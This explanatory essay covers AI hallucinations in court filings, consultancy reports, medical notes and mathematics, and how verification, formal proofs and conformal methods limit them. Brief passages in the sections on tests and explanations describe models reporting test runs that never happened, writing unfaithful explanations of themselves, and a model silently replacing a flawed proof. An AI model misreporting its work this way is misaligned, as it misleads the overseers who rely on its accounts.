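In a Chicago case, a brief for the city's housing authority misrepresented the law in 14 places. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports that the court ordered one of the authority's lawyers to pay $10,000 and the law firm to pay $49,500 towards the opposing side's legal fees.

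Most cases end more mildly. In Canadian figures reported by Droit-inc, 42% of cases ended with a warning and 35% with no recorded sanction. When that happens, the opponent who spent hours looking for nonexistent rulings usually has to absorb the cost.

People without a lawyer have the most to gain from a chatbot's help and the least ability to check it. Liu and colleagues point out that many US opinions are available only through paid services, and they want courts to provide free access. That would help, but the number of cases involving AI errors is still rising in Canada, where a free database, CanLII, already covers most court opinions. In one review, 83% of the decisions involved people representing themselves. They may not know that they need to check a chatbot's answer, or may find the case it cites but be unable to judge whether it supports their argument.

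According to Droit-inc, Quebec Superior Court Chief Justice Marie-Anne Paquette has found that documents from people without lawyers are now better written but contain more fictitious references, which courts have to verify one by one.

Lawyers can no longer plausibly say they didn't know that AI can fabricate material. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new draft without reading it or having it checked again. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

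According to Scientific American, an Alabama lawyer promised in a filing not to cite invented cases again, then did so in the next sentence. A Boston University experiment described in the same article may help explain why warnings fail. Researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its mathematics. Some said they already trusted it with mathematics, and some said they were short of time.

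### Government, consultancy and research

In court, an opponent has a strong reason to look up every citation. Official reports and research papers usually have no opponent, so a false reference can remain longer.

Even public authorities have brought invented material into court. GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian investigation, reports at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 involving AI-invented material. The authorities publish no figures, so journalists had to find the cases. The Crown Prosecution Service apologised to the High Court after two invented cases appeared in extradition appeals. In November, The Guardian reported that an acting senior prosecutor had cited another invented case.

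The same investigation found that a police officer had used Microsoft Copilot to write the personal statement of a woman whose former husband had threatened her and her children with a knife. The officer uploaded a transcript of conversations and asked for a tough, emotional statement that would move the judge. Such a statement is supposed to tell the court, in the victim's own words, what the crime did to her. Looking up citations would not reveal that a chatbot wrote it, so someone would have to ask the victim.

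In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee for a report on the welfare system. The report cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the problems after the government had published the report. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI model. The department that commissioned the report said the recommendations had not changed.

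If the recommendations didn't depend on the references, the errors may have done little damage to policy. But the department had paid for the references, and readers had taken them as evidence for the recommendations. Either Deloitte or the department could have found the errors before publication by looking up each reference.

In June 2026, TechRadar reported that a report on AI by another large consultancy, KPMG, was full of AI hallucinations (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI*). In the article, GPTZero, an AI-detection company, warned that false citations are increasing. GPTZero has also reported invented references in papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

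GPTZero sells detection software, so it benefits when people worry about false citations. This matters little for a single reference, which anyone can look up, but more for claims about a trend, because the total depends on what the software flags and how carefully people check the flags. A reference with a wrong year or a misspelled author's name may be an ordinary human mistake.

Knowing about the problem does not prevent these errors either. Scientific American mentions *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI is shaping public debate, whose author acknowledged that it contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had fabricated or misattributed. False quotations also harm the people they are attributed to and any later author who repeats them.

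### Medical notes and advice

Many doctors now use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes. Research on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, gave an early warning about such tools. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found that the model sometimes added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, some of them violent. The problem was worse for people with aphasia, a language disorder, who tend to pause longer when they speak. Whisper generates text token by token, as a chatbot does, and it sometimes produced words where the recording contained no speech.

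These tests used versions of Whisper from 2023, so they do not measure how often current products make errors. The invented sentences read like the rest of the transcript, so a reader can find them only by comparing the transcript with the recording, which is impossible if the recording no longer exists.

More recent products have similar faults. In May 2026, a CBC health story, reposted on home.social, said an audit had found that AI note-taking tools intended for doctors in Ontario produced incorrect and incomplete information as well as hallucinations. The audit concerned the province's purchasing process, so it is evidence of how the tools performed when officials were choosing them. It doesn't show how often errors reach patients' records or whether anyone was harmed.

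Errors in notes also differ in severity. A note that gives the wrong day for a follow-up call and a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy each contain one error, but only the omission could kill the patient. As in any summary, the omission is also harder to catch than the wrong detail.

The doctor who was in the room is in the best position to find such errors. But memory fades over a day of appointments, and checking every note carefully would use up much of the time saved. The next doctor to treat the patient has only the note. If the note omits an allergy, that doctor may conclude that there isn't one, which could harm the patient.

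Doctors also make mistakes in notes and diagnoses without AI, so the useful comparison is between their work with and without the software. That comparison can favour AI. In Chanda and colleagues' study, for example, dermatology physicians corrected far more errors than they introduced after seeing the system's advice. A hospital could reasonably accept that trade-off, but it would still have to look for the new errors, which may affect different patients from the old ones.

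Members of the public have less knowledge to fall back on. In a randomised trial, Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave people written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be involved and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult a language model, while the control group could use any sources they liked. The models usually named a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but the people who used those models did no better than the control group.

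Participants often left out important details, and the models' replies could mix good suggestions with bad ones, which participants had to tell apart. The trial used models now several generations old, and newer ones might reply with better questions. But someone at home with chest pain has no colleague or opposing lawyer to check the answer, and may have to decide within minutes whether to call an ambulance.

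## When it is reasonable to rely on an output

A lawyer with forty citations and one free afternoon can't check everything, and neither can a doctor with a full ward. They need a way to choose. A simple rule is to check an output when

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss that finding it would avoid, and c is the cost of the check, including any delay. The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average. (The rule ignores false alarms, where a check leads someone to "correct" a right answer.)

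### A citation, a discharge summary and an emergency

Suppose a chatbot drafts a legal brief in which 6% of the citations are bad. Half of those refer to invented cases, and half refer to real cases that don't support the claim. Suppose also that a hospital system drafts discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue, and that 2% of the drafts contain a serious medication error. All the figures in the table are hypothetical.

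| Check | p | d | L | Loss prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up whether the case exists | 3% | 100% | $5,000 | $150 | $5 |
| Read the case, once found | 3.1% | 90% | $5,000 | about $140 | $300 |
| Read through the draft summary | 2% | 30% | $20,000 | $120 | $8 |
| Compare the draft with the patient's chart | 2% | 90% | $20,000 | $360 | $25 |

Looking up the case is clearly worth a minute of the lawyer's time. Reading it is not worth an hour if we count only the lawyer's own loss of $5,000. If the losses of the client, the opponent and the court bring the total to $20,000, reading the case prevents about $560 of loss and is worth the hour. Courts punish lawyers who skip the reading partly because lawyers would otherwise have too little reason to do it.

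Both checks on the discharge summary pass the test, but comparing the draft with the chart is better. Its benefit exceeds its cost by $335, compared with $112 for reading the draft alone. A doctor who only reads the draft will miss most omitted drugs.

In an emergency there may be no time for any check. Suppose a warship's system classifies an approaching aircraft as hostile, the crew has 40 seconds to respond, and confirming the classification takes five minutes. The cost of checking now includes whatever the aircraft does in the meantime, so it may well exceed the benefit. That is a reason not to check, but it isn't a reason to fire. If wrongly acting on the output costs A and wrongly ignoring it costs B, acting is better when

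$$pA < (1-p)B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{B}{A+B}$$

Suppose sending an ambulance needlessly does 1 unit of harm and failing to send one to a heart attack does 50. The dispatcher should act on a system's warning unless the chance that it is wrong exceeds 98%. For the warship, suppose shooting down an airliner does 50 units of harm and holding fire against a hostile aircraft does 5, because the ship has other defences. The crew should fire only if the chance of error is below about 9%. These units are crude, and people will disagree about them. The crew also can't work out the chance of error in 40 seconds, so someone has to have measured it beforehand, under realistic conditions.

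### When the chance of error is unknown

Applying the rule requires the value of p for the case at hand, but published error rates are averages. Suppose a check costs $20 and finds 90% of errors, and an error costs $1,000. The check is worthwhile if p is above c/(dL), or about 2.2%. A user who reads that the model is wrong 1% of the time would not check. But the model could average 1% by getting 0.1% of routine questions wrong and 9.1% of obscure ones, if 90% of questions are routine. The user should then check the answer to every obscure question, but may not know which questions are obscure. The model's tone and stated confidence are unreliable guides.

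The break-even value of p is still useful when p is unknown. Suppose a wrong dose could kill a patient, a loss the hospital values at $1 million, and that a $25 check would find 90% of such errors. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about one dose in 36,000 is wrong. To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below that, testers would need about 108,000 test cases with no errors. A doctor who lacks such evidence should check the dose.

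A low d is a different problem, because review then catches few errors, however large the loss from each one. If 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 30% of the errors, 3.5% of all outputs are still wrong after review. Wen and colleagues' reviewers caught roughly 30% of the story model's most persuasive wrong answers. The review may even do harm. If the family doctor skips a check because a hospital doctor signed the summary, the patient could be worse off than if nobody had signed it. An organisation can estimate d by planting known errors in the outputs and counting how many its reviewers find, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

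### Quoted sources, abstention and tests

Retrieval lowers p. In the HalluHard test, web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, though it still left far too many errors for a court filing. If the system also quotes the passage it relies on, checking becomes much cheaper, because the lawyer can read the quoted paragraph and its surroundings in five minutes, at a cost of $25. Even if that exposes only half of the misdescribed cases, it prevents about $77 of the lawyer's own loss, so it passes the test that reading the whole case failed. Software can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in a source, but it is less good at detecting when the judge was summarising the losing side's argument.

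Abstention lowers p for the answers that remain. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran cut the share of GPT-5's answers that were wrong from about 47% to 25%, but it raised the share of questions left unanswered from 7% to about 44%. Having to look elsewhere for those answers is inconvenient for users, but usually less harmful than acting on a false answer.

Tests are often the easiest way to check computer code, because a machine can rerun them after every change. How many errors they find depends on which cases they cover. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028, but gives the wrong answer for 2100. If the same model writes the code and the tests, the same mistake may appear in both. It also matters who runs the tests, because a model's output sometimes describes test runs that never happened.

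### Formal proofs and OpenAI's mathematics

A formal proof covers every case, including the ones nobody thought of. Mathematicians write it in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. A logical gap is very unlikely to get past the kernel. OpenAI's recent mathematics shows how much this matters to a reader, because some results have formal proofs and others don't.

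On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly from an unreleased model, on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

One formalised result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The 199-page paper claims to rule out zeros in a region where no one had done so before. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can run the checker and read those nine lines. For an unformalised result, they have to follow the whole argument, and sometimes the arguments it relies on too. A 62-page paper on whether equations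 have solutions in fractions depends on two other new papers in the release, both of which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. It also revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two used. The kernel would have rejected a formal proof that depended on that error. Accounts differ on who noticed the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

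Three of the 722 results were withdrawn, but mathematicians hadn't checked all the others, so the error rate may be higher. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, and some of the unformalised proofs to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the model's failures. The company posed about 4,000 problems, and without the failures outsiders can't tell how often the model writes a convincing proof that is wrong.

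In a smaller exercise in February, OpenAI attempted all ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, the company considered at least five attempts likely to be correct. By then, experts had found an error in one attempt that the company had been confident about.

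Readers have even less information for judging OpenAI's claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding all 1,147 pages until a committee of five physicists is convinced, which makes d zero for anyone outside the committee.

### What a formal check leaves open

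Lean checks the statement somebody typed in, which may not be the one they meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (here, a closed and bounded set of numbers) reaches a maximum. The formal version should state that "there is some point x whose value is at least as high as that of every point y". If the model swaps the order, the statement becomes "for every point y there is some point x whose value is at least as high". This is trivially true because x can be y itself, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists cruder failures that also compile, including an empty file and a file that defines a difficult concept as "True".

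Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often Lean code compiles but misstates the original mathematics in *Beyond Compilation*. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. Their best system, built on GPT-5.2, produced statements that compiled 87.2% of the time, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. People reviewed all the rejected translations and confirmed errors in 23.8% of the statements. Feedback from Lean helped the system produce code that compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from statements the judges rejected.

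Newer models did much better. The judge rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in total, but a further review by other models found real errors in only 4. Research-level statements may be harder to translate than textbook ones, so somebody still has to read the translations. There isn't much to read. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an analysis by Kallel and El Louadi of another AI release, in which the statements that a person had to audit were a small fraction of the checked proof.

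A faithful statement doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². They asked Astra to write that proof in Lean, but it returned a correct one, which compiled and so hid the original mistake.

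Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The paper states a bound that uses four extra derivatives, while the Lean code proves a weaker one that uses five. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and Hansen told the Hindustan Times that the Lean code probably does solve the problem. A reader who wants only the main theorem can rely on that code, but it does not prove the stronger bound for anyone who wants to build on it.

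Most work has no formal statement to check in the first place. Nobody can write a theorem that says a discharge summary is complete.

### Removing claims until an error rate is met

Conformal methods offer a weaker guarantee for ordinary prose. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply a general statistical technique to an answer's separate claims. The user chooses a tolerable error rate α, such as 10%, and the system removes doubtful claims until it meets that rate:

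1. Collect n example questions with the model's answers. Split each answer into claims, give each claim a confidence score, and have someone label the claims true or false.
2. For each answer, record the highest score that any false claim received. Removing every claim at or below that score would have left only true ones.
3. Sort these n numbers from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
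4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

With 99 examples and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th number. If it is 0.85 and a new answer contains claims scored 0.97, 0.91 and 0.62, the system deletes the last one. The guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor. If they are close to random, the threshold will be very high and the system will delete nearly everything. An empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims.

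The proof assumes that the new question and the examples are exchangeable, roughly meaning that they could have come from the same pool in any order. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists ordinary ways this assumption can fail, such as differently phrased questions or a change in the model that writes the answers. A hospital that calibrated the system on cardiology patients and then used it in the maternity ward would lose the guarantee.

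Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all questions. The rate could be 99% for common conditions and 50% for rare ones. So the method gives a defensible p for a class of cases, but not for an individual patient.

Deletion can also cause harm. If the system assigns low confidence to "allergic to penicillin" and removes it, the summary still meets its target error rate but is more dangerous. In a calculation, later steps may depend on the deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining steps still form a coherent argument, but this can't restore a missing fact.

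### Whether testing can replace an explanation

None of these safeguards explains why a model gave its answer. The debate over whether that matters predates chatbots, and two papers from 2019 argue the opposing sides well.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people should stop trying to explain opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She wrote that a second model's explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original model. She also disputed that opaque models are generally more accurate. For records with meaningful entries, such as age and number of previous offences, simple models often do as well. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary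 system that American courts use. A defendant can notice that the court has the wrong number of offences when there are only three rules, but a typing error can go unnoticed when a secret formula uses over a hundred inputs.

The philosopher Alex John London replied to this kind of view in the *Hastings Center Report*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is still unclear. Doctors have also adopted harmful treatments because their mechanism seemed plausible. London argues that careful testing of whether something works can justify its use, provided the testing covers that specific use. Demanding an explanation as well, he argues, may lead to more deaths if the explainable system is less accurate.

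That condition is hard to meet with a general chatbot. A lithium trial covers one compound, a dose range and a diagnosis, whereas a chatbot accepts any request in any wording, and its developer may replace the model next month. If a model makes no errors in 1,000 test cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, but only for cases like those in the test. London's argument works better if a hospital narrows the task, for example to discharge summaries from one department with a fixed version of the model, and repeats the test after every update. Rare cases will still be missing from the test set, so someone has to keep counting errors once the system is in use, as regulators do for drugs.

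Rudin's alternative, an interpretable model such as a short list of rules, can't draft a discharge summary. But many high-stakes decisions don't require a generative model. A bank that scores loan applications works from a table of numbers, and using a chatbot would add opacity for little obvious benefit. Rudin's criticism of explanations of opaque models also applies to the unfaithful explanations that generative models write about themselves.

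### Where the law requires reasons or oversight

Some laws require human oversight or reasons for decisions, however accurate the system is. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or ignore an output. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to the warship case.

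Article 14 sets no minimum for d. A company could appoint a reviewer who has the power to override every output but catches very few errors, and a regulator would have to argue that such oversight isn't effective.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. The company or authority that made the decision must explain the system's role in it and the main elements of the decision, which is much less than explaining what the model computed. The amending law postponed a different chapter, so the article's original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the right depends on the high-risk classification rules, which apply from December 2027, and it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before then.

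EU data protection law already goes further for fully automated decisions. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it has to give them to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

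In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle people to the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the regulation has no exception for complicated models.

A lender could ask a chatbot to assess a loan application and explain any refusal, and the chatbot might write "insufficient length of employment". This reason would be specific and readable, but it would be false if the model had responded to something else in the application, such as a postcode. Neither the lender nor the applicant could tell from reading it.
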